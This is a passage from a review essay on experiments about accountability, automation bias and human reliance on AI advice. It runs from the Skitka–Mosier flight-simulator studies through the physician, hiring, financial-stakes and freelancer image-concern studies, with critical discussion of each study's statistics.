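In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick varied what students were accountable for when working with an automated aid. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than students who were not accountable. Accountability for other aspects of the task did not reduce these errors.

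That fits Lerner and Tetlock's condition that the audience should care about accuracy. It also makes sense because the parts of the task compete for attention. The joystick needs constant correction and a gauge needs an occasional glance, so a student who expects questions about one part of the job has a reason to neglect another. Nobody can attend to every part of a complex drone, so Wilkins suggests that an organisation might hold its operator accountable for the part where it most needs her attention, such as navigation or reconnaissance. He leaves the idea for later research.

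Skitka, Mosier and Burdick attributed omission errors to lapses in vigilance. They attributed commission errors partly to failing to consider the other information and partly to believing that the aid's judgement was better than one's own. Accountability for accuracy has a fairly direct effect on vigilance, because it gives people a reason to keep looking at the gauges. It is less clear why it should weaken the belief that the aid's judgement is better, since a student who believes this could follow the aid because she wants to be accurate.

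In this task, fewer errors of these kinds almost certainly meant better decisions. If a student checks a gauge and finds it in the red zone, she presses the same button the aid recommended, so checking gives her no reason to reject correct advice. However, checking would take time and attention away from the joystick.

The effect also depended on who the audience was. Wilkins points out that in the earlier experiments the researcher acted as an authority figure and stayed nearby. People tend to comply with authority, so some of the improvement could have come from the researcher's presence and might fade when the researcher leaves. Wilkins also notes that most of these experiments are short, so they don't show whether people stay careful for a week.

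### Professional pilots

The evidence from professionals is weaker. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, summarise parallel experiments in which students and commercial pilots used automated aids in simulated flight. In each experiment, participants who saw themselves as accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors than those who did not. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) report similar results in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*.

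Both summaries compare people who felt accountable with people who didn't, not people whom the researchers made accountable with people whom they didn't. The fuller account of airline pilots, published in 1998, reports both comparisons, with different results. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. The link between feeling accountable and checking appeared only when the researchers later regrouped the pilots by what they had said about themselves.

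Such a link can arise even if accountability has no effect on behaviour. In an invented example, half of a group of pilots are careful by temperament and check the aid 80% of the time, while the others check it 30% of the time. If 90% of the careful pilots and 20% of the others say that they felt accountable, those who say so will have checked the aid 71% of the time and the rest 36%, although the feeling changed nobody's behaviour. Checking could also influence what pilots report, since a pilot who has just spent an hour cross-checking instruments may conclude that she must have felt accountable.

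Random assignment removes these problems, because careful pilots are as likely to end up in one group as in the other. The result without a significant effect is therefore better evidence of what happens when an organisation announces that pilots will have to justify themselves. Accountability may still affect how pilots work, though. Airline pilots already answer to a captain or an airline, and to a regulator, and they may carry that habit into a simulator. If so, they would learn nothing new from being told they are accountable, and the pilots who weren't told would feel accountable too. To find out, researchers would need to measure how accountable the pilots in both groups felt. If the instruction made pilots feel more accountable but didn't make them check more, that would be strong evidence against the idea that feeling accountable makes pilots check.

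Some newer research fits the idea that people who already have something at stake gain less from added accountability. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares studies that found automation bias with studies that did not. Of those that found it, five recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, and two gave experts tasks outside their work. Three others gave experts realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of the bias. All four studies that found no bias also used experts on tasks from their own field. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to review the recommendations properly. But the studies are few and differ in many other ways. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions badly misled radiologists reading mammograms, even though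 they were experts.

The pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. This complicates process accountability. When a supervisor asks a pilot how she reached a decision, she may sincerely describe a warning light that never came on, and her account will sound like that of someone who checked. To find out what she looked at, the supervisor needs a record of the flight as well as her explanation.

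### Adding a second crew member

Most cockpits have two people in them, and a colleague's presence might have some of the same effect as an audience. In a related experiment in the NASA report, Skitka and her colleagues had 48 students fly alone and 96 fly in pairs. In each pair, the pilot used the joystick and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot helped to watch the screen while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The researchers told both of them that they were responsible for monitoring. Again, the aid missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

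Earlier research gave reasons to expect either result. People often perform familiar tasks better when others are present, but they also tend to put in less effort when they share a task. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen, and groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

The second crew member made no significant difference to either kind of error. Overall, the student crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, they would both miss only about 10% (0.31 × 0.31), or 0.6 of the six. With 48 crews of each size, the researchers would very probably have detected an improvement that large, although they could have overlooked a small one. The two students were presumably not independent, because they looked at the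 same screen and relied on the same aid, and each knew that the other was supposed to be watching.

A co-pilot shares the task and would share any blame, so she isn't fully an audience, and the experiment doesn't test accountability. It does suggest that adding a colleague is a poor substitute for accountability. A parallel study at NASA Ames found that automation bias also persisted among professional pilots flying in pairs, but it had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

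The same experiment also tested different instructions about verifying the aid's output. The researchers told one group of students that they could verify it and a second group that they had to. A third group also had to verify it, and learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Half of all the students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

| Training | Average number of wrong instructions followed (of 6) |
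|---|---|
| Told that they could verify | 3.84 |
| Told that they must verify | 3.31 |
| Told about the errors and that they must verify | 2.59 |

Only the training about errors made a reliable difference. The on-screen prompt did not, and nothing reduced omission errors. An order to verify therefore achieved little when nobody was going to ask whether the student had obeyed it. Many workplaces similarly have a written rule about checking the software but do not review whether anyone follows it. Explaining what could go wrong did more, even without an audience, but students who received the explanation still followed more than two wrong instructions out of six.

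### Later attempts to extend the effect

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017) used a simulated combat task instead of an aviation task. Fifty-two students, only some of whom were held accountable, searched images and identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the 60% aid made more identification errors overall than those with the 80% aid, but this difference disappeared among accountable students.

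Shah and Bliss take this as a sign that accountability can reduce the harm from an unreliable aid. It may well do so, but a gap between two groups can also close because the better group gets worse. If the four groups were equal in size, each had just 13 students, so one or two careless people could have noticeably changed a group's average. Counting identification errors also doesn't distinguish over-reliance from under-reliance.

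Wilkins tried to remove the authority figure. His participants played a 16-minute game in which they and a computer agent each ran a hospital. They assigned doctors, nurses and surgeons to patients, scored a point for each patient treated, and could lend staff to the agent, which lent staff in return. Half of the participants read on a training slide that a subject-matter expert would interview them afterwards about their strategies. The researcher told the other half that a hard drive had failed and the computer was not collecting data, and left an unplugged drive in view to make this believable. Wilkins analysed the results of 20 people in each group.

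| Average | Accountable | Not accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Staff lent to the agent | 13.9 | 9.25 |
| Patients the participant treated | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Patients the agent treated | 57.95 | 53.2 |
| All patients treated | 137.55 | 135.8 |

The accountable participants lent the agent more staff, so the agent treated more patients and the participants treated fewer. These differences were statistically significant, but the small rise in the combined total was not. Judging from the averages and their spread, the true effect on the total could plausibly be anywhere from about two fewer patients to about five more. The title of the journal version, *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021), describes the clearer result.

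Accountability changed how people behaved here but didn't clearly improve the outcome. Participants may have thought that an expert would approve of cooperation, or at least that generosity would be easier to defend than a high score of their own. But the agent didn't give advice, so lending it staff is not reliance in the usual sense. The groups also differed in more than the interview. People who believe the computer isn't recording anything may treat the session as a game that doesn't count, which alone could explain why they shared less.

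To check whether the slide had made people feel accountable, Wilkins also asked them how prepared they were to justify their decisions to an interviewer, on a scale from 1 to 7. The accountable group averaged 5.55 and the other group 5.95, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The question may not measure how accountable people feel, because somebody who expects an interview has good reason to feel less prepared for it than somebody who doesn't. The accountable participants also did not report more effort or mental strain, which counts somewhat against the idea that they had been thinking harder.

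### From gauges to present-day AI

In the flight task, a student could check the aid by glancing at an instrument that was always right. Few people who use AI today have such a quick and reliable check. A doctor who doubts a suggested diagnosis has to weigh symptoms and test results that may themselves be misleading, so checking the advice can mean making the whole judgement again. Even if accountability makes her as diligent as the accountable students, she will catch fewer mistakes, and her extra work will sometimes lead her to reject correct advice.

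The aid in the flight task also gave short instructions about buttons, without reasons, whereas present systems can produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that such language conveys more confidence than the output deserves and so makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies in that review tested this directly. An accountable person might notice that an argument is weak because she expects to have to defend the decision herself. She might also use the system's argument in her defence, which she could not have done with a bare instruction to press a button.

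Rejecting correct advice was a minor problem for the students in the baseline experiment. They responded correctly to about 94% of the events that the aid handled correctly, so a little more scepticism would have done them almost no harm. People can be much less willing to accept advice from AI. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compares members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy, in a task where they identified something, saw advice and could then change their answer. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The cadets showed less automation bias than the public (3.9% against 9.0%), but their training and experience did not seem to make them similarly more willing to accept correct advice. If accountability only made such people warier, they would accept wrong advice less often but probably make their more common error,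 rejecting correct advice, even more often.

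## Experiments on responsibility for decisions made with AI advice

Since the flight experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, researchers have studied responsibility for decisions made with AI advice on harder questions, such as which illness a patient has or which applicant to interview. Many of the newer experiments tell participants who is responsible instead of having them justify their decisions to someone. For example, a physician may read that a diagnosis is entirely her responsibility, although nobody will ask her about it. Such a statement could make her more careful, but it doesn't make her accountable unless she expects to justify her decision to someone.

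### Warnings about errors and reminders of responsibility

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to imagine they worked in personnel. For each of two jobs, participants had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated how well each applicant suited the job. The researchers planted three errors in each set of ratings. Two applicants had high ratings although they lacked an essential qualification, and one had a low rating because the software didn't recognise an academic title. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

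Everyone read a basic description of the dashboard, and one group read nothing else. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check the ratings. A third group read that European data protection law obliged them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. (The researchers never asked those questions.)

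| Average | Basic description | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Suitable applicants chosen (of 5), first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen (of 5), second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The warning made people check more. The warned group viewed more detailed pages for the first job and read more of the applicants' interviews with a chatbot for the second, and both increases were statistically significant. However, for the first job this group spent only about half as long as the control group on the applicants' overview pages. Telling people that they were responsible had no detectable effect on checking, but the estimate is imprecise. For the first job, the true effect could plausibly range from four fewer detailed pages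 to eight more, and eight would be a larger increase than the one after the warning.

Neither instruction led to better choices. The task may have been too easy to show an improvement, because every group averaged more than four suitable applicants out of five. However, the warned group rated its own decisions more highly than the control group did (4.26 against 3.72 on a five-point scale).

Kupfer and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effect of responsibility. The first is that people judge better when they are responsible for the process than for the outcome, but the third group expected questions about its reasoning, which is closer to process accountability. The second is that people in a laboratory expect to be evaluated anyway, so the control group may have felt responsible too. The third group did report feeling more responsible (3.50 against 2.64 on a five-point scale).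 However, the question was whether they had checked the dashboard because data protection law made them feel responsible, and people who had just read about that law could agree more easily than people who hadn't.

The two instructions also gave people different reasons to check. In the penalty model of checking, the warning raised their estimate of how often the dashboard erred. The statement about responsibility could only raise the penalty, and a few questions from a researcher are a mild penalty.

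### Physicians and shared responsibility

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested 96 licensed physicians and found much larger differences. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, five easy and five difficult, adapted from China's national medical licensing examination. For each case, physicians gave a first diagnosis and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw a diagnosis from OpenAI's AI model GPT-5.2, along with its reasons, and could change their own only if the two differed.

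Liu and Wu randomly assigned the physicians to four groups, each with 24 people after they excluded nine who failed attention checks. The control group received no instruction about responsibility. The other groups first read a statement that said how responsibility was divided between physicians and the AI's developers. In one group the physician was fully responsible, and in another the two sides shared responsibility equally. In the third, which Liu and Wu call dynamic responsibility, reminders of responsibility appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed.

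| Group | Final diagnoses correct | Difference from control, in percentage points (95% interval) | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | | 0.150 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | +0.4 (−8.9 to +9.8) | 0.193 |
| Responsibility shared equally | 49.6% | −9.6 (−19.9 to +0.7) | 0.383 |
| Reminders at disagreements | 71.7% | +12.5 (+4.3 to +20.7) | 0.040 |

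Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no visible difference, perhaps because most of them probably assume this already. The same may have been true of the airline pilots. Sharing responsibility equally may have lowered accuracy, but the evidence is weak. Accuracy was clearly higher with the reminders, and chance is an unlikely explanation even after allowing for the number of comparisons Liu and Wu made.

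The size of the improvement is much less certain. It amounts to 30 more correct diagnoses out of 240, or about 1.25 per physician, but the true figure could plausibly be below 0.5 or above 2 per physician. All the physicians diagnosed the same ten cases, so as few as two cases could account for the whole gain, and a different set might give a different result.

It is also hard to tell how the reminders worked. Physicians in the equal-responsibility group and the group with reminders agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than those in the other two groups, yet the equal-responsibility group ended up with the lowest accuracy and the group with reminders with the highest. If GPT-5.2 was right in most of the disputed cases, switching to its diagnosis should usually have raised accuracy in both groups, and if it was wrong in most of them, switching should usually have lowered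 it in both. Either the two groups differed greatly in how well they chose when to switch, or they differed before they saw any advice.

Liu and Wu found no significant differences between the groups' first diagnoses, but with 24 physicians in each group, they could have missed a gap of eight or nine points. Comparing each physician's first diagnoses with their final ones would largely remove this problem. Liu and Wu also suggest that reminders may reduce automation bias, but their accuracy figures don't show how often physicians accepted wrong diagnoses from the AI and how often they rejected correct ones. The reminders might instead have helped because they led physicians to accept more good advice.

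The procedure already limits some forms of automation bias. Every physician had to make her own diagnosis before she saw the AI's, so she couldn't use the AI as a substitute for examining the case. She could still abandon a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one. If she and the AI made the same mistake, she moved on without reconsidering the case, and a reminder shown only when they disagreed couldn't help her.

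The reminders also combined a rule about responsibility with a prompt, which makes their effects hard to separate. Liu and Wu write that each group's prompt served to "reinforce the responsibility structure and guide final decision confirmation". A prompt that guides a physician through her final decision may improve it even if she ignores the part about responsibility. It is also unclear what each group saw, because Liu and Wu describe prompts for each group during every case but later contrast the reminders with statements that physicians read only before the task. To isolate the effect of responsibility, an experiment would need another group that saw a neutral message at each disagreement, such as "Please review both diagnoses before you continue."

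Liu and Wu think that physicians who shared responsibility may have left some of the thinking to the AI. They acknowledge that this is only a possible explanation, because they didn't measure how responsible anyone felt. Both the equal-responsibility group and the group with reminders reported less mental effort than the other groups. This makes it harder to attribute the success of the reminders to extra effort, since people who check more carefully would normally report more.

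The figures for confidence need a closer look too. Liu and Wu converted confidence to a scale from 0 to 1, scored each diagnosis as 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong, and defined calibration as the absolute difference between the two. If they calculated this case by case, the average gap in the group with reminders would be

0.717 × (1 − *a*) + 0.283 × *b*

where *a* is the average confidence in correct diagnoses and *b* the average confidence in wrong ones. For the gap to be 0.040, *a* must be at least 0.94 and *b* at most 0.14. On the original scale, physicians would have rated their confidence at about 6.7 or higher when they were right and about 1.8 or lower when they were wrong. People who could tell their right and wrong diagnoses apart that well would hardly have got 28% of them wrong.

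The figures look more like average confidence minus average accuracy. If so, average confidence was 0.74 in the control group, 0.79 with full responsibility, 0.88 with equal responsibility and 0.76 with reminders. The reminders would then have barely changed physicians' confidence, and the gap between confidence and accuracy would have narrowed because physicians got more diagnoses right. This difference can also be close to zero when some physicians are overconfident and others underconfident. The result for equal responsibility would still be worrying, because those physicians were the most confident and the least accurate.

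### Holding the AI responsible

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) look at a related possibility, that people check less when they regard the AI as responsible for the result. They had 200 online participants judge whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI was 98% accurate in tests, but the researchers altered some of its input data so that it was right only half the time. About half of the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's answer.

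On average, participants gave up one correct answer to follow the AI and corrected 0.6 wrong ones by following it, which left them with about 0.4 fewer correct answers out of twelve. Those who considered the AI more responsible gave up correct answers more often (correlation 0.32). The correlation with corrected mistakes was weaker (0.19) and was not statistically significant after controlling for trust and perceived transparency.

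Matschak and colleagues argue that explanations make an AI seem more transparent, which leads people to hold it more responsible and therefore to follow wrong advice. Their experiment provides good evidence only for the first step. Participants who saw explanations found the AI more transparent, but seeing explanations correlated only 0.10 with holding the AI responsible and 0.11 with giving up correct answers. With 200 participants, chance could easily produce correlations that small. The evidence for the other steps consists of associations between questionnaire answers and behaviour.

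Participants also filled out the questionnaire after the task. One item asked whether the outcome was "the responsibility (contribution) of the AI", and participants who had just changed several answers to match the AI's could agree simply because the AI had contributed. Following the advice may therefore have led people to assign responsibility to the AI, rather than the other way round. An experiment that randomly varied who was responsible could settle this, but this one randomized only whether participants saw explanations.

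### Decisions that outsiders will review

Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, come closer to testing accountability by varying the purpose of a decision. Accounting researchers distinguish operating decisions, such as whether to sell a building, from reporting decisions, such as what value to give it in the accounts. Investors, lenders and regulators may question a reported value, so the person who reports it should expect to have to defend it.

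In the experiment, 410 online workers each imagined owning a house and estimated its value, either to decide whether to sell it or to state the value on a business loan application. They then saw an estimate 6% below their own, from either a website's algorithm or an estate agent, and gave a final estimate. Some also read that 90% of the adviser's estimates were accurate to within $5,000. The table shows the average weight participants gave the advice, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted in full). The two approximate values follow from averages that Aghazadeh and colleagues report for both advisers together.

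| Adviser | Deciding whether to sell | Applying for a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, accuracy not stated | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Algorithm, 90% accurate | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Estate agent, accuracy not stated | about 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Estate agent, 90% accurate | about 0.67 | 0.79 |

When participants knew nothing about accuracy, loan applicants relied on the algorithm considerably more than sellers did. For example, someone who first valued the house at $300,000 would see an estimate of $282,000 from the algorithm. A seller would then lower the valuation by about $9,500, and a loan applicant by about $13,000. Without an accuracy figure, loan applicants did not come down further than sellers after hearing from the estate agent, which they should have done if they had simply preferred a cautious figure.

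Aghazadeh and colleagues had not predicted this difference. They suggest that people who report to outsiders want to appear objective and think of algorithms as objective. In a follow-up experiment, 101 people chose an adviser for the loan application. Of those told to be objective, 54% chose the algorithm, compared with 37% of those told to be accurate. This fits the explanation, although a difference of this size could be due to chance in such a small group. If the explanation is right, this is a case where image concern increases reliance, because people choose the algorithm for the impression it makes.

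The accuracy figure made loan applicants rely more on the estate agent but not on the algorithm. Aghazadeh and colleagues had expected this because they thought accountable people examine an adviser more critically and forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a person's. But loan applicants already gave the algorithm a lot of weight without the figure, which left less room for an increase. Aghazadeh and colleagues think this explanation is less likely, because the figure didn't make the algorithm seem more credible either.

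Both results depend on a mild form of accountability. The loan officer was fictional, and loan applicants were only slightly more concerned than sellers about justifying their use of the advice (3.82 versus 3.44 on a seven-point scale). The imaginary house had no true value, so the experiment cannot show whether relying more on the algorithm made estimates more accurate.

An audience might also change which advice people follow without changing how much advice they follow overall. In *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc studied selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In one of their survey experiments, 904 Dutch participants did this to a similar degree whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. They found no evidence of automation bias in any of their three experiments.

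The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Civil servants may have become wary of advice that fitted a stereotype because they expected the public to scrutinise that kind of decision. If so, the scandal acted as a form of accountability. But their training could also explain the result, and the experiment had no comparison group of civil servants from before the scandal.

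Busuioc and Alon-Barkat's *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?* describes a more direct test. It repeats the earlier experiment but randomly makes some participants accountable before they decide. The conference abstract gives the design but no results. Average reliance would be a poor measure of whether accountability reduces bias. Suppose people follow 70% of advice that fits a stereotype and 50% of other advice, and accountability brings both figures to 60%. If the two kinds of advice are equally common, average reliance stays at 60% even though the bias has disappeared.

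### Financial stakes without an audience

People who answer to others often stand to lose money as well, for example through a missed promotion. When only money is at stake, the penalty for a wrong answer is the same whether they followed the advice or overrode it, so they can't use the advice as an excuse. But an audience may judge those two mistakes very differently.

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, tested the effect of financial stakes by asking online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each person judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was wrong about roughly half of them. Some expected a fixed payment. Others expected each wrong answer to take $0.80 from a $2 bonus for one set of reviews and $0.10 from a $1 bonus for the other. A final survey asked workers how they had judged the reviews and why they had or hadn't used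 the advice, but the money at stake depended only on whether their answers were correct.

The 45 workers with a bonus at stake changed 16.3% of their answers after seeing the advice, compared with 11.6% among the 40 with a fixed payment. When the stakes were high, workers with a bonus switched to correct advice more often than those with a fixed payment and resisted wrong advice about as well. When the stakes were low, they were worse than the fixed-payment workers at resisting wrong advice. These differences were very small. Accuracy was 49% with the bonus and 48% without it, and guessing would have given about 50%. Haduong and Smith nevertheless conclude that pressure improves decisions made with AI.

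The workers evidently couldn't tell which reviews were fake, so wanting to be right didn't help them. In a second experiment, 76 other workers also saw the words that had influenced the AI's prediction, and their accuracy was 49% with and without the bonus. An audience might not have helped on this task either, because the workers could check the advice only against the text of the review and their own hunches.

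Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026) registered a larger test of financial stakes, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, in which 400 people count objects in pictures. Participants earn $0.25 for a correct count and lose $0.125, $0.25 or $0.375 for a wrong one. The AI is right two-thirds of the time, so someone who always follows it would gain about 12.5, 8.3 or 4.2 cents per picture on average. The researchers record separately whether people look at the AI's answer and whether they adopt it. This should show whether a higher penalty makes people avoid the advice altogether or look at it but reject it more often. The registration contains no results.

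The first experiment in Dharanikota and Ilango's trial varies who is responsible for a forecasting tool's errors, but it may not separate responsibility from trust. Participants who read that an outside team monitors and corrects the tool may feel less responsible, but they also have a good reason to trust it more. If they follow it more closely, either could be the cause. Dharanikota and Ilango also vary what participants know about the tool's development and reliability. This should show how much trust matters, but those participants still read that experts are looking after the tool.

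Dharanikota and Ilango's second experiment separates three parts of accountability that could well have different effects. Liability gives people a reason to look for errors, while monitoring may also make them worry about how their use of the tool looks. A right to challenge the output might make an override easier to defend. The researchers will measure forecast errors as well as how much weight people give the advice, so they should be able to tell whether a change in reliance improves decisions. With about 80 people in each group, they have a good chance of detecting a difference of around 0.45 standard deviations but could easily miss a smaller one. The registration lists no results yet.

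## Experiments on being seen to follow AI advice

Almog, a researcher at Northwestern University, ran an experiment with freelance workers who hoped to be hired again. He varied only what an evaluator could see, to isolate the workers' concern about their image.

### Freelancers with a visible record

In July 2025, Almog hired 450 US freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. Each earned $10 for sorting 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. For each image, workers chose a category and then saw the answer of an AI they knew was right 85% of the time. If the two answers differed, they could keep their own or switch to the AI's, but they couldn't pick a third.

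The workers also knew that 30% of them would get a second job at double the pay, and that scores from a human resources (HR) specialist would guide the choice. For a third of the workers, the specialist saw only the percentage of final answers that were correct. For the others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told all the workers what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had to judge only who would be most accurate in another session of the same task, again with the AI's help. Under these rules, the workers had no reason to avoid good advice.

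| | AI use hidden | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched to the AI's answer, when it disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Visibility lowered reliance and made decisions worse. The small difference in first answers could easily be due to chance, but the other differences are very unlikely to be. The true fall in switching is plausibly between 1.6 and 7 percentage points, and the fall in accuracy between about 1 and 4 points.

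Image concern explains only part of the under-reliance. Workers whose AI use was hidden still kept their own answer in 36% of disagreements, although no worker was as accurate as the AI when working without it. Always taking the AI's answer would have given about 85% accuracy. Workers with hidden AI use fell 5.9 points short of that and those with visible use fell 8.6 points short, so visibility accounts for roughly a third of the larger shortfall. The rest must have other causes, such as overconfidence. With the AI's help, 24.7% of workers with hidden use and 18.5% of those with visible use did beat its 85%.

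### Did the workers become choosier?

Workers who switch to the AI's answer less often can still do well if they put more effort into their first answers or get better at spotting bad advice. Those whose AI use was visible spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but these answers were no more accurate. Almog found that accuracy was unchanged on images where workers switched, though it should have been higher if they had mainly stopped following wrong recommendations. Accuracy was lower on images where they kept their own answer.

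Almog also ran a simulation that randomly reversed 14% of the switches made by workers whose AI use was hidden, bringing their reliance down to the level of workers whose use was visible. This reduced their gain from the AI, measured from first to final answers, from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, close to the actual gain of 20.3 among workers with visible use. The workers with visible use therefore did about as well as if they had rejected good and bad recommendations at random.

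Workers whose AI use was visible could have looked independent while losing fewer correct answers if they had given up only the switches they were least sure about. When AI use was hidden, each switch added 0.78 correct answers on average (23.8 / 30.5), and the doubtful ones should have added less. Workers with visible AI use made 4.3 fewer switches per 100 images and gained 3.5 fewer correct answers, or about 0.8 for each switch they gave up. This rough estimate gives no sign that they gave up mainly the doubtful ones.

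### The fear of seeming unsure

Almog expected workers to worry less if the specialist already thought well of them, so half of the workers with visible AI use also read that the company had assured the specialist of every candidate's strong record on Upwork. This reassurance made no detectable difference. Workers with visible AI use switched less often than those whose use was hidden, by 4.6 points if they read the reassurance and by 4.0 points if they didn't. In a later questionnaire, workers often said that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, and that they had tried to meet them by using less AI.

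The experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, since the results are compatible with the reassurance undoing up to about half of the effect. The reassurance may also have addressed the wrong worry. From a good record on past jobs, the specialist can learn that a worker is reliable, but not whether the worker trusts her own judgment when a machine contradicts her.

Another part of the experiment suggests that this was closer to what workers feared. After the last image, they learned that the company would leave public feedback on their Upwork profile and that they could choose its closing sentence, which could describe them as hard-working, skilled, or confident in their own judgement. Workers in the visible groups also read that the feedback would show whether they had used the AI more or less than average.

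| Sentence chosen | AI use hidden | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-working | 57.3% | 48.7% |
| Skilled | 30.8% | 25.5% |
| Confident in own judgement | 11.9% | 25.8% |

Being hard-working remained the most popular choice, but the share who chose confidence more than doubled. In a later questionnaire, 283 workers rated confidence as the least important of the three traits to show employers in general, but the most important in work that involves AI.

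However, the workers in the visible groups had also read that heavy reliance on AI might concern future employers, and that their sentence could help with this. Almog had given them a reason to worry but had not told them which trait to defend. Their choice of trait is therefore better evidence of what workers think reliance reveals about them than of how many would have worried without a prompt. When given the chance, about 30% of the workers in these groups asked Almog to leave AI use out of the feedback, and he then left it out for everyone.

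### Workers in the evaluator's seat

The fall in switching reflects a penalty that workers expected, because they did the task before anyone scored them. To test whether people in the evaluator's position impose such a penalty, Almog asked 93 rehired workers from the visible groups to score 20 other rehired workers. The evaluators saw each person's accuracy and AI use in the first job. Each evaluator would then get one of these people as a partner, most likely one she had scored highly, and earn $0.25 for every correct answer the partner gave in the second job. Evaluators therefore had a financial incentive to score people only on how accurate they would be.

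Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a person's score by about 1 point, and each extra percentage point of AI use lowered it by 0.36 points. Someone with 80% accuracy and 50% AI use would therefore score about four points below someone with 70% accuracy and 10% AI use. When Almog analysed each evaluator separately, AI use had a statistically significant effect on the scores given by 70 of them, and 69 of those 70 gave lower scores for greater AI use.

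This penalty is large enough to justify considerable caution about switching to the AI's answer. Suppose a worker cares only about her score and expects the HR specialist to judge as these evaluators did. Switching to an AI that is right 85% of the time then helps her only if it raises her chance of being correct by more than 36 percentage points, so she should keep any answer she thinks has at least a 49% chance of being right.

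It isn't clear that the evaluators were wrong to mark people down. The figure for AI use counts only changed answers, so it tends to be high for workers who often get their first answer wrong. If two workers end up equally accurate, the one who switched less probably recognised more of the images herself, and an evaluator might reasonably expect her to do better next time. A test of this would compare second-job accuracy among workers with the same first-job accuracy but different AI use. All the evaluators had also done the first job under instructions that mentioned AI use as something the specialist would see, which may have taught them that it mattered.

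### A video call with no money at stake

Making a good impression on the HR specialist could earn workers another job. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, removed this motive. He recruited 220 people through Prolific, a platform for research participants, and gave them the same kind of task with the same AI. They received $7, plus $5 if their final answer on one randomly chosen image was correct. To learn whether they had won the $5, all of them had to join a one- to two-minute Zoom call with their cameras on. Half knew in advance that the caller would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare it with the average.

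Participants who expected the review changed their answers on 39.5% of images, compared with 44.0% for the others, and were less accurate (78.2% versus 80.9%). Again, the two groups' first answers were about equally accurate, so the difference came from rejecting advice that would have helped.

Participants' chance of winning $5 fell by 2.7 percentage points, so on average they gave up 13.5 cents to look better to a stranger they would see for two minutes. Embarrassment alone therefore seems able to reduce reliance. But mild embarrassment can outweigh a few cents, and it might change far fewer decisions when a mistake has serious consequences for the person.

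Before the call, 42 of the 110 people who expected a review said they felt uncomfortable about it, compared with 27 of the 110 who didn't expect one. Of those expecting a review, 38 strongly agreed that they had made good use of the AI, compared with 55 in the other group. Almog takes this as a sign that some knew they were holding back.

The review combined an observer with a comparison to other people, and either could have affected the results. Someone who dislikes standing out might switch less to be safe, even without knowing the average. The caller was also Almog himself, and participants may have guessed that a researcher who checks AI use disapproves of it, although the instructions used neutral language.

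The drop in AI use came almost entirely from participants who were not white. Almog presents this finding as exploratory. The Upwork experiment, which had about twice as many participants, found no such difference, so chance is a likely explanation.

### How colleagues judge people who use AI

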